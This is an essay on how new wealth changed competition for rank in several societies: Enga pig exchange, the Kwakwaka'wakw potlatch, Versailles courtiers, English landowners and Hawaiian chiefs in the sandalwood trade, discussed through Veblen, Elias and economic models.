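The best record of how leadership changed is the history of one family in the Timali clan of central Enga. Around 1850 Wambi gave away more pigs than anyone else in his clan, but he wore no fine plumes and sang no boasting songs. His son Kepa once gave away about sixty pigs, and he too took care not to cause bad feeling. He killed about twenty pigs for one feast, and some of the meat rotted and had to be thrown into the river. In Kepa's time people began counting pigs in bundles of forty. According to his descendant Kopio Toea Lambu, nobody knew for sure who the real *kamongo* was until people could count the pigs.

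Kepa's son Pendaine became famous along the whole route and had only one wife. Pendaine's son Lambu married twelve. One of Lambu's sons thought his father had about thirty servants, mostly poor men or refugees from other clans, who received land and pigs in return. These stories all come from the family, which had reason to remember its leaders as great.

An organiser could not get rich in the usual sense, because he gave away nearly everything he received. According to Wiessner, he gained fame, he could marry several wives and attract more workers than other men, and people were reluctant to attack someone who kept pigs circulating. To set up a round, he might spend a year or two travelling through 50 to 100 clans, some of them at war. If he cheated, he could lose his position altogether, as one *kamongo* did.

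The risks increased as the network grew. By the early 1950s organisers were using deceit and murder, or starting fights between tribes, to block a round that suited their rivals. Lambu's son Kambao, then about twelve, remembered his father throwing leaves at a rival named Peke in front of a crowd and telling him to close his eyes forever. Peke took revenge by cutting bamboo at a place sacred to Lambu's ancestors. Some months later a man shot Peke, supposedly by mistake. Lambu eventually gave up the Tee and became a Seventh-day Adventist.

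### What became of equality

The ideal of an equal start survived, and in some ways the exchange depended on it. Any family could raise pigs and take part, nobody pooled the clan's wealth, and men still decided clan matters in meetings where each could speak. But men no longer had an equal start in competing for leadership. Wiessner studied 84 sons of leading *kamongo* who lived to adulthood and found that 32 became *kamongo* themselves, while 41 became ordinary men. Sons had travelled with their fathers, knew the exchange partners and often married other leaders' daughters. Leaders told ambitious men from ordinary families to shut up when they tried to speak about the Tee.

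When she asked people to name a *kamongo* from before European contact whose father was an ordinary man, they were shocked to find they could not. She notes that her method misses families that lost their position, because she began with the men people remembered as great. Even so, inherited advantage had clearly grown among people who still thought of men as equals.

This fits a wider pattern in New Guinea. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (2025) compares six gardening societies. Where people moved their gardens often and let old ones rest for more than about ten years, men earned prestige mainly through war, hunting and ritual, and wealth was fairly equal. Where people farmed the same land more intensively, big-men gained prestige by organising displays of wealth and giving it away. A society could change from the first kind to the second without anyone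 wanting prestige more than before.

### How pigs and shells got their value

Since anyone could raise pigs, leaders in eastern Enga looked for wealth that fewer people could get. They chose pearlshells, which came only through distant contacts. They put the shells into bride-prices and peace payments, and paraded them in a fertility cult that spread quickly in the east. Shells never became as popular in central Enga, partly because the big-men there wanted pigs for the Great Wars. Ritual may have made shells more desirable, but its effect was strongest where people already had a use for them.

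In the early 1940s western Enga suffered epidemics, frost and famine, and many people feared the world would end in fire. Four brothers announced that the ghost of their father, Aina, had told them how to prevent it. People were to give up war, peace payments, the bachelors' cults and the Kepele, and sacrifice pigs to the sun. In return, giant pigs would appear, people would find pearlshells in pools, and everyone would be rich. Followers of the cult killed about two thirds of the pigs in western Enga and parts of the north-east.

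People had given up the rituals that supposedly taught them to value pigs, yet they still hoped for bigger pigs and more shells. When the giant pigs failed to appear, they exchanged feathers, salt and forest goods until their herds recovered. The desire for exchange outlasted both the cults and most of the pigs, which is some of the best evidence that it had become a preference in its own right. People's eagerness to believe in wealth without work is also evidence that they resented the work. Big-men helped stop the cult. According to Meggitt, they disliked the idea of riches for everyone, which would have made every man a big-man.

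For generations the Enga made their exchanges larger, whereas Salisbury expected people in their position to turn from seeking power to seeking comfort. He could reply that the Enga had few new comforts to buy before Europeans came. But the Tee exchange kept growing for about twenty years after European goods arrived, and the last round to pass through most of the network began in 1978. By then young men could gain standing and money in government or business, and later attempts to start another round failed.

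## The Kwakwaka'wakw potlatch: wealth given away for rank

Enga men gave away pigs, so the size of their gifts depended on how many pigs their households could raise. The Kwakwaka'wakw of northern Vancouver Island and the nearby mainland gave away goods they could buy with furs and wages, so their gifts could grow much faster. They gave these goods at potlatches, ceremonies where guests witness a host's claims to names and rights by accepting his gifts. Potlatches grew enormously between 1849, when the Hudson's Bay Company founded a trading post at Fort Rupert, and 1921, while the population fell by well over half. Older books call all these people Kwakiutl, a name that properly applies only to some of the groups that settled around the fort.

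### Salmon, stored food and ranked names

The Kwakwaka'wakw were foragers, but they could keep far more than the Hadza or the Ju/'hoansi because they stored food and returned to the same houses each winter. Donald Mitchell's *Kwakiutl*, an encyclopedia entry, describes 29 local groups, each with a winter village of 100 to 750 people. They caught salmon in weirs and traps, made oil from a small fish called eulachon, and dried enough food to last until spring. The heavy house frames stayed standing all year, and families took the wall planks to their fishing camps.

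People could catch salmon quickly, but preserving it took work. Kammler (2009), in *Der Nordwestküsten-Potlatch aus wissenskultureller Perspektive*, a study of the neighbouring Nuu-chah-nulth, points out that women had to cut, dry and smoke the fish, and that chiefs acquired slaves partly to help them. Even so, the stores left people free to spend much of the winter on dances and ceremonies. Graeber's *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2002) quotes the anthropologist Helen Codere, who thought that Kwakwaka'wakw households kept making mats, boxes, blankets and canoes long after they had enough. Codere was giving an impression, not counting hours as Lee did at Dobe, but she described the opposite of what Sahlins expected of foragers.

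Each village contained several kin groups, called *numaym*, which owned fishing sites, houses and a set of names. A name gave its holder a seat at gatherings and the right to perform certain dances and display certain masks and crests. Even a carved feast dish could carry the right to gather berries on a particular piece of land. The usual count for all the Kwakwaka'wakw is 658 seats, ranked from highest to lowest, though Graeber notes that no two informants gave the same ranking. Ideally a name passed from father to eldest child, but it could also pass through marriage, as a gift, or to a man who killed the previous holder. Nobles held the names, commoners had none, and slaves, mostly war captives, ranked below both.

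### One potlatch, from loan to return

An heir's claim to a name was recognized only after guests had seen him take it and accepted property from his family. Willmore's *Banned Practice* reprints several early descriptions of how a host arranged this, including reports by Boas and George Dawson, a geologist who visited in 1885.

In Dawson's example, a man from Alert Bay owns 500 blankets and wants to give away 1,000. He goes to Fort Rupert, announces a date, and lends his 500 blankets there, making the largest loans to people who are well off and likely to hold potlatches themselves. They regard the loan as a debt of honour and usually return two blankets for each one. When he has collected them he goes home, and the people of Fort Rupert follow as his guests.

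Before the potlatch starts, the host's neighbours take turns feasting the visitors while he chases people who still owe him blankets. The visitors grow tired of waiting and join in pressing the debtors, some of whom have to borrow to pay.

The guests sit in order of rank. A noble who holds several seats takes one and leaves a wooden box on each of the others to receive his gifts. The host's family shows its masks and dances, and speakers boast of its ancestors. The host then hands out the blankets, with more for guests of higher rank, and usually takes a name that once belonged to an ancestor. Guests who accept their blankets without protest cannot dispute his claims later. But, as Mitchell notes, he finds out whether they really agree only when he is a guest himself and his hosts have to decide where he sits and how much he gets.

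People also gave property away to repair their standing. Boas knew of a chief on Hope Island whose grandson upset a small canoe near the beach and had to wade ashore. The grandfather was ashamed and gave away blankets so that nobody would have reason to talk about it.

### Coppers, and property destroyed on purpose

The most valuable objects in circulation were coppers, engraved sheets of metal about two feet long, each with its own name. Boas compared them to high-value banknotes. The metal was worth little, but a copper was worth the number of blankets its last buyer had paid for it, and each new buyer tried to pay more. The day after the sale, the seller had to hand out the blankets to his own tribe, paying his old debts first.

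Boas recorded the sale of a copper in the winter of 1894–95. The buyer, a Kwakiutl chief, piled 1,000 blankets on the beach and said he would give no more unless the other chiefs asked. The seller's allies asked in turn for 200, 400 and 1,000 more, and the buyer paid each time. The seller then lay down, pulled his blanket over his face and said nothing until the buyer added another 600. Boxes to carry the blankets and ornaments for the seller's chiefs took the total to 4,000, and the seller accepted. The buyer complained that the seller had accepted too soon and must think poorly of him, and then added another 200 blankets. He wanted people to see how much he could pay, as well as to own the copper. At Boas's price of 50 cents a blanket, the 4,200 came to about $2,100.

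Boas's list of coppers at Fort Rupert in 1893 includes one with almost the same name, valued at 7,500 blankets. If it was the same copper, people quoted values well above what buyers paid.

A man could also shame a rival by destroying property, which obliged the rival to destroy as much or more. In 1885 a chief of the 'Namgis, the people of Alert Bay, broke a valuable copper to humiliate the leading chief of Fort Rupert, who had no copper good enough to break in reply. In front of the assembled tribes, the Fort Rupert chief offered 1,400 blankets for a better one, but its owner held out for more. The chief began breaking off a corner before he had completed the purchase. He then took a new name and put the broken copper on top of a post.

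Outsiders enjoyed such stories and may have exaggerated them. A newspaper article reprinted in *1914* (2022) describes a host named Cesaholis, whose rivals across the water declined his invitation because they were holding a potlatch of their own. He loaded a sailboat with blankets, flour, bedroom furniture, mirrors and two gramophones, set its sails and pointed it towards them. The reporter was making fun of him, so the details are doubtful. Kammler thinks that writers have greatly overemphasized destruction, and that most potlatches followed strict rules that kept rivalry under control.

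### How the gifts grew

The records of individual potlatches are patchy, and hardly any of the figures come from a careful count.

| Date | What changed hands | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1700s | Over 300 skins, six slaves, a copper and two major titles, from a bride's father to her husband | Family history that Boas's informants told much later |
| 1885 | 1,000 blankets | Dawson's made-up example of a typical potlatch |
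| 1889 | 6,600 blankets, 300 pairs of silver bracelets, 40 large canoes and food | Newspaper forecast before the event |
| 1892 | 5,300 blankets | Newspaper headline |
| 1921 | Canoes, motorboats, pool tables, sewing machines, gramophones and cash | Later accounts, with no reliable total |

The 1889 forecast, reprinted in *1889, BC* (2023), valued the gifts at $10,000. The blankets would have been worth about $3,300 at Boas's price, so most of that sum was for canoes, bracelets and food. Graeber writes that gifts in this period came to include tens of thousands of blankets and, at the extreme, fifty phonographs or a thousand silver bracelets. The marriage in the first row shows how much property a great family could hand over before any trading post existed, though it was not a potlatch.

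Meanwhile the population fell. The Hudson's Bay Company estimated about 8,575 Kwakwaka'wakw around 1835, after disease had already killed many. About 2,000 remained when Boas began his work in the 1880s, and about 1,000 in 1929. The 6,600 blankets of 1889 therefore came to more than three per person.

The survivors also had more to spend. They traded furs for goods at Fort Rupert, a missionary opened a sawmill at Alert Bay, and by the end of the century men were fishing for canneries where women cleaned and packed the catch. Fewer people also shared the same salmon streams. Johnsen (2016), in *The Potlatch as Fractional Reserve Banking*, says that wealth per person on the coast rose at first, and that potlatches became larger and more frequent as it did. Higher incomes made bigger potlatches possible, but people could have spent the money on food or houses, or worked less.

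Headlines from June 1907 in Willmore's collection suggest that the Kwakwaka'wakw put the potlatch before work. One reports that a potlatch at Alert Bay was making cannery owners anxious, and another that it was over and people were going to work.

### Why people spent the money on potlatches

Masco (1995) remarks in *It Is a Strict Law That Bids Us Dance* that one could write a history of anthropology from the theories scholars have applied to the Kwakwaka'wakw potlatch. Ruth Benedict, for instance, attributed it to a paranoid and megalomaniac streak in their culture. But a lasting character trait cannot explain why potlatches grew so much after 1849, and most other writers have looked for something that changed.

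Codere's *Fighting with Property* (1950) argued that potlatching replaced warfare, according to ABC BookWorld's summary. In a speech that Johnsen quotes from the book, a Kwakwaka'wakw man recalls seeing streams of blood in his youth, until white people came and "stopped up that stream of blood with wealth". Boas was also told that men had once earned standing through bravery as well as gifts, but that rivals now fought only with property. British gunboats made raiding dangerous from the middle of the nineteenth century, so an ambitious man had fewer ways to make his name.

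This explains why rivals turned to giving, much as Enga tribes gave up their Great Wars once exchange brought them as much wealth with less loss. But it does not explain the size of the gifts. Potlatches began before the peace and were still growing in the twentieth century, long after the raids had stopped.

**Loans.** Boas thought the potlatch was an investment at interest. He reported that a man who borrowed five blankets returned six after a few months, seven after six months and ten after a year. A man with poor credit could pawn his name for 30 blankets and had to pay 100 to get it back.

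Boas also explained how a boy of ten or twelve might start out. He borrows 100 blankets and gives them away to his tribe. People make a point of giving him back three times as much within a month, so he has 300. He lends these out and has about 400 a year later. He then pays his lenders 200 and has about 200 left.

Kammler objects that Boas confused the loans that paid for a potlatch with the gifts given at it. Edward Curtis, a photographer who published a volume on the Kwakwaka'wakw in 1915, wrote that a man who asked for interest on a potlatch gift would be ridiculed. Guests owed something in return, but nobody calculated it as a percentage. Dawson's account supports this distinction, since the host he describes doubles his blankets by lending them before the potlatch.

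Interest alone also cannot explain the growth, because it only moved blankets from borrowers to lenders. The boy came out ahead because older relatives chose to be generous. For everybody to give more, new blankets had to come in from trade and wages. Lending probably sped up the growth, since it let one man gather the property of a whole tribe, and each host then tried to give more than the last. The yearly rate of 100% may also have been new. Graeber thinks it plausible that the Kwakwaka'wakw copied it from some early moneylender at Fort Rupert.

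In the 1960s Andrew Vayda and Stuart Piddocke argued that potlatches moved food from groups with plenty to groups in need. Salmon runs did vary from river to river, so a group that fed its neighbours in a good year might depend on them in a bad one. But the Kwakwaka'wakw and other coastal peoples had separate words for feasts and potlatches, and Kammler points out that ordinary feasts, which were much more common, could already have shared out the food.

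Potlatch gifts also went mostly to the people who needed them least, because the highest-ranking guests got the most. Nobles were not even supposed to finish their portions at feasts, though Graeber warns that this rule may have been recent. A need for food is a particularly poor explanation for the growth of potlatches, which happened when there were fewer people to feed and shops sold flour.

The economist Johnsen thinks potlatches protected each group's salmon streams. In this account, when one group has a good run and its neighbours have a bad one, the neighbours have few fish to catch and so lose little by going to war, while the lucky group has a lot to lose. The lucky group gives its neighbours gifts so that they stay away, and expects similar gifts when its own run fails.

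Guests at a potlatch witnessed the host's claims to fishing places. When two chiefs claimed the same place, they sometimes gave away or destroyed property until one could not match the other.

By the early twentieth century, commercial boats were catching salmon at sea, so controlling a river mattered much less. Johnsen accepts this, and suggests that people defended the potlatch so stubbornly because it had also become a kind of bank. Coppers served as security for loans, and people owed one another far more blankets than existed. He calls the evidence for this "preliminary, casual, and thin". His theory requires that people used the credit for profitable investments such as improving salmon streams, but in the loans that Dawson and Boas describe, people borrowed in order to give goods away.

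Masco argues that earlier theories of the potlatch underrate the effect of colonisation and leave out Kwakwaka'wakw beliefs about the cosmos. Each *numaym* traced its leading family to a founder who came down to earth, often as an animal, and took off his mask to become human. A chief who took the founder's name publicly became that founder, and gave things away because the founder had. Some scholars think that gifts of animal skins also kept souls moving between animals and people, though Graeber notes that no Kwakwaka'wakw text states this directly.

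Such beliefs are hard to test against blanket counts, but they explain why people cared about names, which the theories about food and credit do not. The epidemics probably made the ceremonies more urgent too. Each time a noble died, an heir had to take the name, which required a potlatch.

If the number of seats stayed at 658, there were about 13 people for every seat around 1835, three in the 1880s and one and a half in 1929. Eventually there were fewer grown men than seats. Kammler describes how people who were not nobles constructed family trees to claim vacant names, then had to prove themselves by giving away more than their rivals. Nobles tried to keep the names from these claimants, and kept most names from women, through increasingly complicated inheritance rules.

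The move to Fort Rupert made this rivalry worse. Tribes that had lived far apart became neighbours, invited one another more often, and had to settle how their chiefs ranked against each other. The company's blankets were all alike, so anyone could count them and see who had given more.

The rivalry did not ease when there were seats to spare, because a seat was a positional good. More people could now have one, but only one person could have the first, and nobody could be sure any longer who was entitled to it. More people also had the money to compete, which added to the rivalry, much as Siane bride-prices rose when there were more shells for the same number of brides.

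Reports from the time fit this account. Both George Blenkinsop, who had lived among the Kwakwaka'wakw for many years, and a missionary told Dawson that potlatching had once been almost entirely for chiefs but had lately spread to everybody. The Coast Salish, further south, had potlatches with little rivalry. Kammler suggests that this was because their commoners lived partly in separate settlements and could not rise by giving. Of the changes after 1849, the combination of vacant names, new income and crowding best explains why the gifts were so large and why potlatching spread to commoners.

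### The ban, and what Kwakwaka'wakw people say

Missionaries and officials thought the potlatch wasteful and an obstacle to assimilation, and Canada made it a crime from 1885. Anyone who took part could go to prison for two to six months. The law was so vague that a judge released the first man arrested, in 1889, and people took this as permission to continue. Parliament later rewrote the law so strictly that, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, Indigenous people who exchanged gifts or ate together at Christmas could be accused of potlatching. From 1913 Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge of Indian affairs, pursued potlatchers much more vigorously.

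On Christmas Day 1921 Dan Cranmer, a 'Namgis chief, held a potlatch for at least 300 guests at 'Mimkwamlis on Village Island, out of sight of the police at Alert Bay. In *Bringing the potlatch home* (2018), McRae reports that officials charged 45 people and offered to keep them out of prison if the whole community gave up potlatching and handed over its regalia. Most of the community agreed, but 20 men and women still went to prison for two or three months. Officials took about 750 masks, headdresses, coppers and other objects, and paid about $1,400 for them.

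Although this was one of the largest potlatches ever held on the coast, rivalry was not the main reason for it. Cranmer had separated from his wife. According to The Advocate, her family returned the property he had given them when the couple married, and he passed it on to the guests with a great deal more. His son Bill told Knowledge Network that the potlatch settled all the hereditary transfers of property, dances and names. Part of the total therefore came from the marriage repayment, which Kwakwaka'wakw custom required to be larger than the original gift.

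Bill Cranmer describes potlatches as a way of keeping history. His people had no writing, so they invited witnesses to every important event and relied on them to remember it. The Discourse's *As Christmas approaches, 'Na̱mǥis hereditary chief recalls mass arrests* lists naming children, marrying, passing on rights and mourning the dead among the occasions, and treats the potlatch as a form of government. This is closer to Kammler's account than to Boas's. Kammler thinks Boas should have said that people confirmed their rank at potlatches, since most heirs had been chosen long before.

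The ban also provides evidence about wants, because it made potlatching harder. Many people continued anyway, moving their ceremonies to remote inlets or dancing on one occasion and giving the gifts privately on another. This suggests a strong preference, but many of them also had money at stake. Dawson thought older people supported the potlatch largely because almost everyone was a creditor or a debtor, and Boas warned in 1898 that abolishing it would wipe out savings people were relying on in old age. Dawson also met younger people willing to give it up, and some of their successors did, as they became Christians or took more interest in the wider economy.

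Canada dropped the ban in 1951. Two museums opened in Kwakwaka'wakw communities in 1979 and 1980 to house the regalia that Canada had begun to return, and the Kwakwaka'wakw still hold potlatches. Few debts from before the ban can have survived until then, so the revival is better evidence that people valued the ceremony for itself than their resistance to the ban was. But the government's attempt to destroy the ceremony also gave the generation that revived it a new reason to value it.

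### An old want with new money

Long before the Kwakwaka'wakw had company blankets, they dressed by rank. Wasdon (2019) writes in *Kwakwaka'wakw Blankets* that chiefs and their families wore sea otter, lesser nobles wore mountain goat, bear, marmot or deerskin, and commoners wore cedar bark trimmed with fur. Wasdon, who is 'Namgis, was describing tradition rather than excavated evidence, but the account agrees with family histories, in which great families were already exchanging skins, slaves and titles in the eighteenth century. Chiefs also inherited names that meant "Envied", "Always Giving Potlatch" and "Throwing Away Property". In the nineteenth century people began to want company blankets, which they used in the same way as furs and found easier to count.

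Boas thought that the Kwakwaka'wakw wanted wealth mainly for the festivals it let them give. Figures from the Cowichan, a Coast Salish people in the south of Vancouver Island, support this view. Officials valued their personal property at $407,000 in 1888 and at $80,000 a year later. The local agent explained that most people had stopped collecting property for potlatches because the ban had made potlatches risky. If the agent was right, about four fifths of what they had owned was meant to be given away. People may have hidden their property or lent it out, so the true fall was probably smaller.

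Salisbury expected people who grew richer to compete for power first and turn to comforts later. The Kwakwaka'wakw bought comforts such as sewing machines, gramophones and pool tables, then gave them away to win or confirm their rank. They could want a gramophone for its music and also want to be known for giving fifty away, so their purchases alone do not show that comfort had replaced rank as a goal.

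The nobles, then, mainly used new wealth to pursue something they already wanted. Commoners' wants are harder to judge because nearly everything Boas and his assistant George Hunt wrote down came from nobles, who said that commoners did not even marry properly. When the two men asked commoners about their families, the commoners said they were too ashamed to talk about them. Commoners may always have wanted names and lacked the means to claim them, or they may have started wanting them when they saw their neighbours succeed.

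## Leisured upper classes: French courtiers, English landowners and Hawaiian chiefs

Kwakwaka'wakw hosts had to earn or borrow the property they gave away, but people who live on rents or tribute do not. In 1930 Keynes looked to such people for signs of how everyone might live once scarcity ended. In the essay that forecast a fifteen-hour week, he called the wealthy an advance guard camping in the promised land. Their absolute needs were satisfied, leaving only relative ones. He thought most of those with an independent income but no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to find a good way to live. He also believed nervous breakdowns were common among well-to-do wives, who had lost their traditional tasks. He gave no figures for either claim.

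There is much more evidence about French courtiers, English landowners and Hawaiian chiefs, but they are a poor guide to a society in which everyone is comfortable. They had leisure because peasants, tenants and commoners worked for them. They also ruled those people, so they had more reason than most to defend their rank. A French duke who lost the king's favour could lose his income, and a Hawaiian chief who lost a war could lose his land or his life. Casino dividends, which some Native American tribes pay to every member, are a closer parallel to the future Keynes imagined.

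### Veblen's theory of leisure and waste

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen wrote that economists usually assumed people acquire goods in order to consume them. He thought the stronger motive was emulation, the wish to match or outdo other people. Once a family has enough to eat, he thought, it values property mainly as evidence of success, and because its neighbours are getting richer too, it never has enough for long.

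Veblen argued that wealth brings status only when other people see evidence of it. A rich man can provide that evidence by wasting time, which Veblen called conspicuous leisure, or by wasting money, which he called conspicuous consumption. Nobody can watch him being idle all day, so he needs something to show for his leisure. Veblen's examples include fine manners, a knowledge of dead languages, and well-bred dogs and racehorses, all of which take time that working people do not have. Conspicuous leisure can be hard work, and Veblen wrote that it gradually becomes "a laborious drill in deportment".

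Veblen gave two extreme cases. Some Polynesian chiefs were said to have starved rather than lift food to their own mouths, though he noted that a taboo on touching the chief's person might partly explain this. A king of France supposedly sat too close to a fire and burned to death because the servant whose job was to move his chair was away. Veblen told both stories partly as jokes, and neither is good evidence.

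If Veblen was right, upper classes should avoid useful work even when it would pay well. They should spend more whenever their rivals do, even if they cannot afford it, and lose interest in a luxury once lower ranks can copy it. They should also care much less about luxuries that nobody else sees. This last prediction is the most useful test, because a person who enjoys fine things for their own sake would want them in private too. War, government, religion and sport fit the theory. Veblen classed them as honourable occupations for a leisure class because they show prowess or authority and produce nothing.

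### Versailles

Louis XIV moved the French court to Versailles in 1682. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in *The Court Society* that the king used court life to control nobles who had once been powerful enough to rebel. According to *Norbert Elias, The Court Society*, a University of Oregon summary for students, nobles had previously ranked one another by the age of their families, their wealth and their power in the provinces, but at Versailles they cared most about how close they stood to the king.

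Court ceremonies let everyone see who was close to the king. When he got up, nobles entered his bedroom in a fixed order, and a few had the right to hand him particular pieces of clothing. When he went to bed, he chose someone to hold a candlestick, although the room was already well lit. According to the Kirkus review of the book, the duc de Saint-Simon, whose memoirs were one of Elias's main sources, received only one such task in the three years after he fell into minor disfavour.

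Rank also determined how much a family was expected to spend. Whatever his income, a duke needed a visibly grander house than a count's, and many nobles went bankrupt keeping up the houses their rank required. Elias repeats a story about the duc de Richelieu, who gave his son a purse of money to spend like a great lord. When the young man brought it back unspent, his father threw the purse out of the window. Nobles could not easily earn more, because those who went into ordinary trade risked losing their noble status. They borrowed instead, and came to depend on the king for pensions and paid offices.

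Elias thought French courtiers' heavy spending made sense in its setting. Although overspending could cost a merchant his credit, a courtier who spent too little risked his standing, along with the appointments and marriages that supported his family. His rivals faced the same risk, so they all had to keep spending.

The same pressure kept people performing ceremonies they disliked. Elias retells a story from Madame Campan, who served Marie Antoinette. One winter morning Campan was about to hand the undressed queen her chemise when a lady of higher rank came in and claimed the right to do it. A duchess and then a princess arrived, and each took over the task in turn. The queen stood cold with her arms crossed, muttering that it was hateful. None of the ladies could give up the privilege without seeming to give up her rank. Someone who saw only their behavior could easily conclude that they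 all loved the ceremony.

Later historians have disputed much of Elias's account. Jeroen Duindam's *Myths of Power* compares it with some fifty years of historical research. A German review from 1996 concludes that Elias's larger theory, in which European manners became steadily more "civilised", is a nineteenth-century fantasy. The reviewer still found Elias's way of studying power useful, provided one remembers that both sides gave and received. The king needed great families to command his armies and govern his provinces, and they expected pensions and posts for their relatives in return. Some spending at court was therefore an investment, which paid off for some families.

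Most French nobles never lived at Versailles, so Elias's account fits only a small part of the nobility. Saint-Simon may also be a biased source, because he cared intensely about precedence and resented losing favour.

After Louis XIV died in 1715, the regent moved the court to Paris for seven years, and much of high society's life shifted to the nobles' town houses. Nobles no longer had to attend the daily ceremonies at Versailles, but they went on building and entertaining on a grand scale. This suggests they were competing with one another as well as obeying the king, as Veblen would expect.

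### English landowners and the model of patience

English landowners had secure rents, and most passed up the chance to multiply their fortunes in industry from the eighteenth century onward. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, attribute this to the preferences that parents in different classes taught their children.

In their model, parents care about their children and can, at some cost, shape two of their preferences. One is patience, or how much weight a child will give to later life. The other is the taste for leisure, or how much pleasure a child will get from free time. Teaching a daughter to play the piano raises her taste for leisure, and preaching the virtues of an austere life lowers it. A much simplified version is

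satisfaction = spending when young + *B* × spending when old + *A* × free time,

where *B* is patience and *A* is the taste for leisure.

Suppose that an artisan's son will have 20 to spend in the first half of his life, while he learns his trade, and 80 in the second, when he has his own workshop. A landowner's son will have 50 in each half. Raising *B* from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 8 to the artisan's son's satisfaction but only 5 to the landowner's son's. If teaching thrift lowers a parent's own satisfaction by 6, only the artisan will do it. Riding lessons that raise *A* by 0.1 add 6 for a landowner's son with 60 free hours a week but only 2 for an artisan's son with 20.

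Children's preferences then affect which work they choose. A patient son is more willing to go through a long apprenticeship, which gives him a reason to teach his own children patience. Over generations, families that started out identical can become quite different. This divergence depends on how hard it is to borrow. If the artisan's son could borrow against his later earnings, he too could spend 50 in each half of his life, and his parents would have no special reason to make him patient.

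Doepke and Zilibotti then introduce a new way to invest that rewards people who can wait, as industry did. Only the artisans take it up, so their families grow rich. But their heirs have income from capital and more free time, so parents start teaching them to enjoy leisure. After a few generations their taste for it matches the landowners'. Doepke and Zilibotti call the decline that can follow the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after the merchant family in Thomas Mann's novel.

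The model fits the broad outline of British history. Of the 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 with fortunes of over a million pounds, 95% were landowners, compared with 7% of the 273 who died as millionaires between 1900 and 1939. Landowners bought few government bonds and little East India Company stock, although they were far richer than the middle-class people who bought them. In samples of Londoners from 1760 and 1800, the elite took part in leisure activities three to five times as much as other groups. A study of 1,149 British business leaders found that third-generation owners did clearly worse than founders.

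Younger sons are a useful test, because the eldest usually inherited the estate and his brothers had to find other careers. Most Cambridge students in this period came from landowning families.

| Careers of Cambridge graduates | 1752–1799 | 1800–1849 | 1850–1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 60% | 62% | 38% |
| Landowning | 14% | 14% | 7% |
| Teaching | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| Law | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Banking and business | 0% | 0% | 7% |

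Landowners' sons avoided business even when they had no estate to run. But the table partly reflects who enrolled at Cambridge, since a boy whose family intended him for business had little reason to go there.

The upper class did take some part in industry. Peers and gentry made up about 1.4% of the population at the start of the nineteenth century and 2.3% of the founders of large industrial firms between 1750 and 1850, slightly more than their share. The middle class, with just under 30% of the population, supplied 85% of founders. Given landowners' wealth, it is puzzling that they did not found more firms. As late as 1880, fewer than 5,000 of them owned over half of the land.

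Doepke and Zilibotti treat landowners' debts as a sign of impatience. By the middle of the eighteenth century many families had been in debt for generations. One observer in 1847 estimated that between half and two thirds of the country's land was mortgaged. Owners often had no other way to raise money, because legal restrictions called entails stopped them from selling. People at the time blamed much of the debt on payments to relatives, but the historian David Cannadine, whom Doepke and Zilibotti quote, thought most of it went on social prestige and a landowner's traditional responsibilities. A patient man might also borrow for those purposes if, like Elias's courtiers, he thought his family's position depended on them.

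Landowners' sons may also have been able to enjoy business but stayed out because their friends would have dropped them. Veblen's theory would predict this, and Doepke and Zilibotti concede that it is hard to distinguish from a difference in tastes. They argue for tastes because gentlemanly values spread to other classes even as the aristocracy was losing its dominance. They also note that few rich businessmen bought great estates, although many rented land in the country for their leisure. Aristocratic privilege came with owning land, so someone who rented it presumably wanted the leisure itself, though he could also have wanted to impress his guests.

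The historians Harold Perkin and Joel Mokyr offer another explanation, that businessmen had wanted to be gentlemen all along. On their view, the founder who worked long hours and the grandson who went hunting had the same ambition and differed only in wealth. The rented estates are some evidence against this, because families who had always wanted to join the gentry would probably have bought land when they could afford it.

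### Hawaiian chiefs and sandalwood

Hawaiian chiefs, or *aliʻi*, lived on food, goods and labour that commoners owed them. In about 1790 American captains began taking sandalwood from the islands to Canton. Oakley estimates in *Very Dull & No Business Doing* that Hawaii exported 6.1 million pounds of it between 1804 and 1813. American ships carried another 9.8 million pounds to Canton between 1817 and 1821, probably most of it Hawaiian. The trade gave the chiefs a large new income in foreign goods.

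Hawaiian chiefs at first spent much of their wealth from trade on weapons. Rival kingdoms on the islands of Hawaiʻi and Maui were at war, and Kamehameha, the king of Hawaiʻi, used sandalwood to help pay for guns and ships. One visitor in the 1820s heard that there were 600 to 700 pieces of artillery on the islands.

By 1810 Kamehameha had united the islands, and chiefs, who now had much less chance to win land by fighting one another, turned to other purchases. New England traders brought them carriages, billiard tables, house frames and sailing ships, according to an account reprinted in the Punahou Bulletin's *January 1823*. Hawaii Public Radio's *Episode 33 Iliahi and Capitalism with Dr Sam Gon* (2016) explains that chiefs also signed promissory notes, promising to deliver a set amount of wood later, and that their debts rose quickly. Kamehameha's son Liholiho was already in debt when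 he paid an enormous price for the luxury yacht *Cleopatra's Barge*. An account in Far Outliers' *Failed Hawaiian Colony on Erromango* (2009) describes how he renamed it the Pride of Hawaiʻi and cruised the islands with his family and leading chiefs.

In the lecture *Cosmologies of Capitalism* (British Academy, 1989), Sahlins argued that the chiefs bought these foreign goods to pursue Hawaiian ends. A chief's rank depended on *mana*, a divine power that showed in his splendour, and rare goods from overseas added to that splendour. Chiefs who could no longer compete in war could still outshine one another, so they wanted whatever was newest and most elegant. Sahlins contrasted them with the Kwakwaka'wakw chiefs, who competed for rank by counting blankets and giving them away, and so wanted blankets that were all alike.

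*Anahulu* (1992), a history of the Hawaiian kingdom that Sahlins worked on with the archaeologist Patrick Kirch, has a chapter on the sandalwood years called "The Political Economy of Grandeur". *De Sahlins a Claude Lévi-strauss*, an article that develops his argument, credits him with showing that one must understand local systems of exchange to understand how they connect with capitalist trade.

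The chiefs wanted splendour before there was any trade. When Captain Cook visited in 1779, high-ranking Hawaiians wore feather cloaks so fine that his surgeon doubted European craftsmen could match them. By Bowles's standard, the carriages and silks are weak evidence of a new preference, because they were new ways for the chiefs to satisfy an existing one.

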